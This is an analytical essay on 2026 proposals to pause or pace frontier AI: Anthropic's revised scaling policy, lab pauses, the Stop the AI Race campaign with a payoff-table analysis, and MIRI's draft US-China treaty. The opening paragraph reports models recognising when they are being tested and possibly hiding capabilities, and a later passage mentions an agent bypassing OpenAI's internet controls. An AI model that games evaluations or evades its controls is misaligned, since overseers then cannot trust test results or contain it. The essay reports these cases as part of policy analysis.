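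The first assumption becomes doubtful if a model can tell when it is being tested, because it might then hide what it can do or behave better than usual. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it, but a good result is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

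Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This is a serious problem for Righetti's suggestion, because the most convincing experiments may be too slow to trigger a halt.

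The same uncertainty affects tests of whether a model can speed up AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but said ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has warned that current evaluations may be too immature for if-then commitments.

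An institute could avoid some of these problems by treating an unclear result as a failure. Anthropic did something similar when it added the relevant safeguards to models it could not clearly place below a threshold. But adding safeguards to a product costs much less than halting its development, and Anthropic found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for industry-wide action.

### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

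Companies have made conditional promises of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have published a policy for keeping the risks of their strongest models acceptable. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause if the safeguards were not ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 2.0, from October 2024, retained the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

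Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this unconditional promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do. These commitments cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has a lead over all competitors | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
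| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, the situation campaigners worry about most. Anthropic has not committed to delay in that case, though it clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

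Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, government action had been slow, and it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards on its own. It also argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically replacing hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

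### OpenAI's call for rules and safety cases

OpenAI's position moved in the other direction in 2026, at least in public. In August it paused its largest planned training run while it rewrote its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 9, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. That month OpenAI also called for safety cases before frontier training continues.

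This would reverse the burden of proof in the Observatory's treaty, since a developer would have to justify continuing even if no test had failed. It would also extend the term beyond its usual meaning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies it to deployment in a given context, whereas a model in training is unfinished and its eventual uses are unknown. Much would depend on who judged the argument. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which arguments are adequate, which would prevent a company from approving its own.

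Supporters of a conditional treaty can point out that Anthropic weakened its promise partly because its competitors had not made the same one, and a treaty would bind them all. Supporters of an immediate pause can reply that a government in a close race would have the same excuse, and that ambiguous test results would make it easy to use. The Observatory could answer this objection by letting unclear results trigger the halt. But the strongest models already produce unclear results, so such a treaty might stop them almost as soon as it took effect. Governments that reject PauseAI's proposal would then have little reason to prefer this one.

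## Asking companies to pause if their rivals do

When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, it argued that a careful company that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. Stop the AI Race, the San Francisco campaign, accepts that argument, so it asks each leading company to promise to stop building new frontier models and move to safety work if the other major labs credibly do the same. A company that made this promise could keep building frontier models until the others joined.

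### From London to San Francisco

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who founded the campaign, first made the request to a single company, Google DeepMind. In September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside its London offices. He followed another activist, Guido Reichstadter, who was already refusing food outside Anthropic's headquarters, as The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported. In a statement posted as *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. His open letter specified companies "in the West and China". He told Dazed that many people had misread the request as a demand to stop at once, but he meant it as a first step towards a coordinated halt.

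By March 2026 the campaign was asking Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei the same question. Nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). In its invitation, Stop The AI Race (2026) added "independent auditors ensuring compliance" to the demand. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) linked the march to Anthropic's policy change a month earlier.

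The demand is unusually precise for a street protest, and its precision won over at least one marcher. After the July march, Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would not have joined a protest against AI in general, but admired the "elegance" of this request.

### When a promise is enough

Whether such a promise could work depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rival is paused. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each either pause or race. The numbers in the table are invented. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and T is the payoff to a company that races while the other pauses.

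| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| A races | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If they race, each gets only 1, because both take more risk and neither gets ahead. A company that pauses while its rival continues gets 0.

Suppose first that T is 2. If A expects B to pause, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it pauses. If A expects B to race, it races too, because 1 is better than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither company wants to cheat, but each worries that the other will. If A thinks that B will pause with probability p, A does better by pausing when:

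3p > Tp + (1 − p), or p > 1 ÷ (4 − T)

At T = 2, A has to be more than 50% sure that B will pause, and at T = 2.8, more than 83% sure. Public promises and outside auditors can help by giving A reasons to trust B.

Now suppose that T is 4. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing instead of 0 by pausing. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1, although both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the labs' position. Assurance doesn't help here, because A would race even if it were certain that B had paused.

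Someone outside the two companies would then have to change the payoffs. If a government punished every company that raced, a penalty greater than 1 would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. If the government caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be greater than 2.

Whether a promise holds a company back therefore depends on T, the payoff from racing alone, which in turn depends heavily on how dangerous the company thinks its own work is. A company might value winning alone at 6 and a catastrophe at −10. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at d, T = 6(1 − d) − 10d = 6 − 16d. With the other payoffs unchanged, T falls below 3 once d is above about 19%. For a chief executive who puts the danger at 1%, T is almost 6, so a promise would not hold that company back. This is awkward for the campaign, because people who think AI can be built safely are more likely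 to be running AI companies.

Unlike A and B, a real company has to trust several rivals at once. If it has five, and each is independently 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all five do is only 59%. But a real company can also start again if it catches a rival cheating, so the cheat gains only the lead it builds up before anyone notices. Frequent checks reduce that lead and lower T. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the checks would have to be very frequent.

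### What the chief executives answered

Hassabis has come closest to agreeing. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing. He replied, "I think so," according to a passage from Robert Wright's newsletter that appears in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always hoped the labs would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. The campaign treats this as a first success, though it also reports that he called international coordination a key bottleneck. He was only saying what he would advocate in a hypothetical case, and he did not commit Google, DeepMind's owner, to anything. Trazzi himself says that a chief executive who "expects" to pause has not promised to.

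Amodei's position in early 2026 is harder to establish because the campaign has paraphrased it in two ways. In its March invitation, Stop The AI Race wrote that he told the Davos audience he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. In its invitation to the next march, it reported him as saying only that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. The campaign also quotes him as saying that he could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. These remarks suggest that he saw DeepMind, but not China, as a rival he could trust.

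The campaign argues that OpenAI has already promised something similar, because its charter commits it to stop competing with another lab that is closer to AGI. But under that clause the other lab would keep going, so it is not a promise of a joint pause.

In July, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in became public, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signatories on July 28, 867 of them named. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that they wanted the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development as it becomes automated. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed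 the letter and said that the world would at some point need to pace AI, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Some chief executives signed too. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In their defence, a company that stops alone gets the worst result in the payoff table. But that doesn't explain why none of them made the conditional promise, which would require nothing of them until the others joined.

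On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that all four of the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported on September 15.

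Critics questioned whether the companies meant it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for it to slow down. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Such audits are one way a company that pledged to pause could show its rivals that it had stopped.

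### Pacing and pausing

Amodei's agreement with the campaign is narrower than it sounds, because he supports pacing rather than a pause. A pause would stop all new frontier training runs until it ended, while pacing would let companies keep training stronger models but take longer over each one. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also said that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

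Amodei (2026) went further on November 30, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. A reciprocal pause that included China would address only the first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that covered every relevant party; a no would mean that China is not his main objection.

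Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block the training of a model above certain capability thresholds if its safeguards had not improved to match. For the company concerned, this would be a pause with a condition for ending it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this to a cap on computing power but suggests no values for the thresholds, so nobody can tell yet how often regulators could block training.

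### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work during 2026. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent bypassed its internet controls. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic wrote in August that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in November it delayed its next model.

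| Company | What stopped | For how long | Outside the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | About two weeks | Other kinds of training |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in its new safeguards | Less capable models |
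| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks | Other training |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Existing models and safety work |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Models already on sale |

Amodei said no incident had prompted the November delay, and Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. This resembles the shift to safety work that Stop the AI Race wants, but on a small scale.

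Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too little. He imagines that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the six waiting periods would add only 84 days in total.

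These episodes are good evidence that a company can stop a large training run at short notice and survive. They also weaken the claim that competition makes any delay impossible. Anthropic accepted a delay that Amodei called "very substantial" while Google, by Freedom Bunker's count, was releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. But a pause of a few weeks is much easier for a company to bear than an open-ended halt. None of the pauses depended on what a rival did, so they did not test a promise to pause if rivals do. Each company chose what to stop and decided when it was safe to start again. Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

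### What "credibly" would require

The campaign does not define "credibly". It suggests only independent auditors, and does not say what they would inspect. A company might stop pretraining but still improve an existing model with reinforcement learning, or collect better methods to use after the pause. Its rivals would need to agree beforehand whether that counted as cheating. Auditors would also need a way to check the use of computing power, which is a separate technical problem.

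The experience of the labs' first outside evaluators shows how hard this could be, even with willing companies. Mowshowitz finds that the labs have not given the evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Payment is also a problem. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A rival might reasonably hesitate to stop work on the word of an auditor that could lose such a large contract.

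The campaign is also unclear about whose agreement the condition requires. Its slogan refers to every other *major* lab, but its March invitation also says "every other lab in the world", which would let one small company block the pause. In July, Trazzi asked the companies to stop if every other major company "(and China)" did. A campaign can leave such details to negotiators, and exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* quotes Trazzi saying that "we can enforce this" once everyone has agreed. Agreeing first and settling enforcement later makes sense in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma, companies would have little reason to accept strict enforcement later unless a government imposed it.

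### Whether antitrust law allows it

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. A joint promise to stop building better models looks a lot like such an agreement, even if the motive is safety. *Coordinated Pausing* calls this a major obstacle to its plan, in which all developers would pause after one model failed a safety test. The paper describes four versions of the plan: a voluntary pause under public pressure, a collective agreement, a shared auditor, and a legal duty to pause.

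Trazzi's demand is closest to the first version. He wants a separate public statement from each chief executive, and any company may decide on its own to slow down. That reduces the legal risk but may not remove it, because a court could treat matching statements as an agreement.

Miller (2026) explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that the labs could discuss joint limits on their pace. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. They were partly talking about different things, since Altman meant shared standards for safety and monitoring, which are easier to defend in court than a joint limit on progress. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that safety talks can go ahead without it. They may well be right about safety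 talks, but a joint halt would need stronger legal protection. The fourth version would provide that protection, because companies that obey a law are not making a deal with one another.

### Investors and new competitors

A pledge by today's leading companies would not stop their investors from moving money to a new lab, or their researchers from leaving to join it. Shareholders could also press a paused company to resume. So far they have tolerated short delays. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after it announced its November measures, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have expected the delay to end in January.

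Newcomers are a bigger threat to the pledge. Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the leaders stopped, a company outside the agreement that kept working at its present speed could catch up in about that time. The condition would then no longer be met, and every other company would be free to resume.

The American Conservative makes the opposite complaint, that pacing would create a cartel and shut out new companies with rules only rich ones can afford. Both objections can be right, the first about a voluntary pledge, which favours newcomers because it doesn't bind them, and the second about a law that covers everyone, since established companies can more easily pay for lawyers and audits. Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier companies. This would spare small firms until they approached the frontier, when exempting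 them would become dangerous.

Researchers could also make a conditional promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes surveying them about what would make them act, then asking them to pledge to walk out together if an agreed condition is met. A researchers' pledge might reach competitors that a company pledge would miss, because a new lab can raise money faster than it can train experts. Including researchers in China would still be hard, as the paper acknowledges.

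Trazzi has increasingly turned to governments. In September, after Amodei and Altman called for government help and the federal government had not acted, he asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city. A city pause could bind a new lab in San Francisco, but not DeepMind in London or a lab that moved its work elsewhere. By November 14 the campaign was asking for a treaty between the United States and China, La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reported.

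## A treaty between the United States and China

Stop the AI Race wants the United States and China to negotiate a treaty that bans superintelligence. The most detailed text for such a treaty comes from MIRI, whose researchers published a draft in November 2025 and a short summary in May 2026. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, has fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons for them and on older treaties with similar clauses. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

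### The fifteen articles

| Purpose | Articles | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | I, II | No member state develops superintelligence or lets anyone in its territory do so |
| Training limits | IV, XIII | Report and approval above 10^22 FLOP; no further training of existing models above 10^23; no new runs above 10^24; tests of the resulting models |
| Institutions | III | An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body |
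| Chips | V, VI, VII | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents go into declared facilities; inspectors track new chips and check how owners use them |
| Research | VIII, IX | Limits on work that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier |
| Compliance | X, XI, XII | Inspections, protection for whistleblowers, disputes and, as a last resort, force |
| Change and exit | XIV, XV | Amendment by the council; withdrawal on 12 months' notice |

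Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, but the treaty hardly depends on it, because it treats any developer who breaks the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. This largely answers Dean Ball's objection that a ban must define what it forbids. The drawback is that a harmless translation model would count as an attempt at superintelligence if someone trained it with too much compute.

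The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agree. It would appoint a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body, which would keep the definitions and limits up to date. In an emergency the Director-General could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and place it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an owner of a smaller cluster could not easily train a forbidden model in secret. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately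 owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

The treaty would also use access to AI chips to encourage countries to join. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sellers would normally have to refuse customers in non-member countries. The council could cap yearly chip production so that no country stockpiles chips and then leaves the treaty.

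Taiwan complicates such a treaty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it accepts international inspection of those sites under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

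### One training run under the treaty

Suppose an American company wants to train a language model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the formula 6ND, the run takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is between the monitored and the forbidden level. On 160 H100s it would last four or five days. The company would have to go through these steps:

1. The US government reports the run to the Technical Body before it starts. The report includes all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
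2. The Technical Body's staff examine the data under supervision, and the company logs their access. They can refuse the run if the company shows them too little. They also agree in advance on small changes that the company may make during training.
3. American and Chinese inspectors come to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both sides must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors may not take any data away.
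4. Training begins. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.
5. The Technical Body may test the finished model and use the results to decide whether the limits should change.

The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision and gives the company no appeal. The US government could dispute a refusal before the council, but China would have to agree to any remedy.

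A run of 10^21 FLOP would need no permission, while one of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal unless the Technical Body made an exception. It could do so for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but the United States and China could each veto an exception.

### What people could still do

People could keep using existing AI models, and companies could run them on monitored chips. Hobbyists and students could train small models freely. Scientists could develop AI for particular tasks, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or factory robots, as long as the work did not advance AI's general abilities.

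The permission to keep running existing models may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to developing superintelligence just by being run. But the leading labs now use their models to help build better ones, so negotiators in late 2026 would have to decide whether to control how people run existing models too.

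### What would end the halt

The treaty has no end date, and none of its articles says when training may resume. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
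- A single, globally monitored project would develop the technology with caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they do not want to rely on that being enough.

AI might shorten the wait by doing the alignment research. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be dangerous before anyone has solved it. Their doubt is reasonable, but it again raises Ball's objection that scientists cannot establish safety just by thinking about it.

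The decision to end the halt would formally be an amendment, which takes effect only when every member of the council agrees. Either China or the United States could therefore keep the halt in place even after the other country and most scientists thought it safe to resume.

A country could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable all its large AI clusters and advanced chip-making machines. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, the members would still act against it. These terms are much stricter than those in Miotti's treaty, which requires only six months' notice. But a government that wants to race has little reason to hand over its chips first, and Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation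 Treaty. They mention a stronger option, in which each country could permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave it out of the draft.

### The restrictions on research

Article VIII is probably the hardest part for a democracy to accept. It covers research on better general training methods, ways to spread training over many sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. The Technical Body would sort this work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and banned research. The article would also prohibit funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

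Scher and colleagues say restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they include research limits because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the compute cap. Anyone who rejects those limits should therefore also doubt that the cap would last for decades.

Free speech protections are one obstacle. The United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy is constitutional. A ban on teaching certain algorithms would raise the same question and affect many more people, since anyone can study machine learning at home.

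Another problem is that the same method can improve both a medical model and a general one. PauseAI's limits on publication have this problem too. Researchers could ask the Technical Body for a ruling, but they often don't learn what a method is good for until they try it.

Enforcement might be easier than it sounds for the largest projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier models. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in the organisations that worry them most. Governments could also pay these staff to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a small group using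 ordinary computers to develop an entirely different kind of AI would be hard to find.

### Two countries with a veto

The council's design gives the United States and China a great deal of power over other members, who could suggest amendments but couldn't stop the council from ignoring their suggestions and changing the treaty without their consent. A French laboratory would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and no French official would have a similar say over American runs. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that these two countries lead in AI and that a small council can act quickly, though they leave room for more members. The design is realistic about power, but it may be hard to persuade France or India to join, and the halt would have gaps without them.

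The veto would also prevent either country from weakening the limits alone, which protects the halt from a change of government or pressure from industry. But it would let either country block a permanent tightening of the limits. The council would have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved, and one refusal would be enough to let it become outdated. A special inspection of a suspicious site also needs the council's consensus, so a member could block an inspection of its own territory.

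Commercial rivalry could also make the approvals a source of conflict. A Chinese inspector who refused to approve an American company's training run would cost a competitor money, and American inspectors could respond in kind. Each side's inspectors would also see the other's training code in detail. The draft includes provisions to limit what inspectors can copy, but they could still remember useful ideas.

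### Six stages towards the treaty

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path in six stages, which they present as an illustration and not a recommendation:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar systems, and begin to track chips and share information.
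2. Senior officials set up secure channels, report on their most consequential systems each year and tell each other about major training runs beforehand.
3. The two countries negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. Developers build it safely.

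The early stages would require little of either country, and governments could value them even if they never intended to halt anything, so completing them would be weak evidence that the treaty was coming. The hard decision comes in the third stage, when the two countries would first have to give up something they want.

### The protests of November 14, 2026

Five days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Stop the AI Race held its fourth demonstration since March. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and supporters met in about twenty cities, including Montreal and Berlin, La Nación reported. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, took part in Washington. About a hundred people marched in Paris, where Clémence Peyrot of the French group Pause IA said that companies could not be trusted to guarantee people's safety and that only a treaty between states could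 stop the race.

Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who was at the San Francisco protest, told AFP in a report carried by the Greek site Enikos that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

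The campaign had described a somewhat different agreement in July. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported that it wanted a temporary halt to more powerful frontier models, including Chinese ones, while existing systems stayed in use and researchers moved to narrower applications and safety. Like the Statement of 2025, a ban on superintelligence need not affect any model that companies are training now, although it sounds more drastic than a temporary halt. MIRI's draft would do both, banning superintelligence and stopping frontier training to prevent it.

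### What Trump and Xi agreed

The leaders had already discussed AI that year. In September, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the dialogue is not necessarily about the systems the protesters fear. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump also ruled out a slowdown, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind.

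On November 19, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, without listing any. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence but not defined it. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

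The clearest result of the talks concerned weapons. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in every major military decision that uses AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

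That same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", The Daily Jagran (2026) reported. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully. A treaty like MIRI's is the kind of regulation he rejected.

The table compares the results with MIRI's first stage.

| First stage of MIRI's path | Position after Shenzhen |
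|---|---|
| Joint declaration by both leaders | An understanding on military AI, known from Bessent's account |
| No first use of AI cyberattacks on vital systems | Not among the announced results |
| Sharing information about risks | An incident channel, agreed in principle |
| Tracking chips in preparation for verification | US export controls, aimed at China and not shared with it |
| Talks with other interested governments | Trump opposes global rules |

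The two countries have therefore completed only part of the first stage, though a working incident channel would also begin the second. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the channel's scope and operation remain unclear. On November 16, three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

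Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to address import duties and the tariff truce there, but does not mention a treaty on AI.

### Whether China would stop

The most common objection to any American halt is that China would carry on, openly or in secret. Chinese policy gives the objection some support. Xi has promoted open-source AI at home and abroad, and proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran. MIRI's draft would forbid publishing the most useful new methods, so China would have to abandon much of that policy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. China is also short of advanced chips, so its companies particularly need efficient algorithms, and Article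 VIII of the draft would restrict research on them.

Other evidence suggests that Beijing might at least negotiate. Its account of the Shenzhen meeting called for closer coordination on AI risks, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. China already regulates algorithms strictly and directs the industry centrally, so it could probably impose a halt on its own companies. It would also benefit, because a common cap would erase the American lead, as Scher and colleagues concede. Trump's remark that China wants to stop American progress also suggests that Beijing might be willing, unless he meant that China hopes only the United States will stop.

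None of this shows that China would accept limits on itself. Xi can favour human control of AI and still want the most powerful AI that people can control. But the agreements announced so far don't limit training for either side, so China has not had to respond to a concrete offer. For now, of the two governments, only the American one has publicly refused to slow down.

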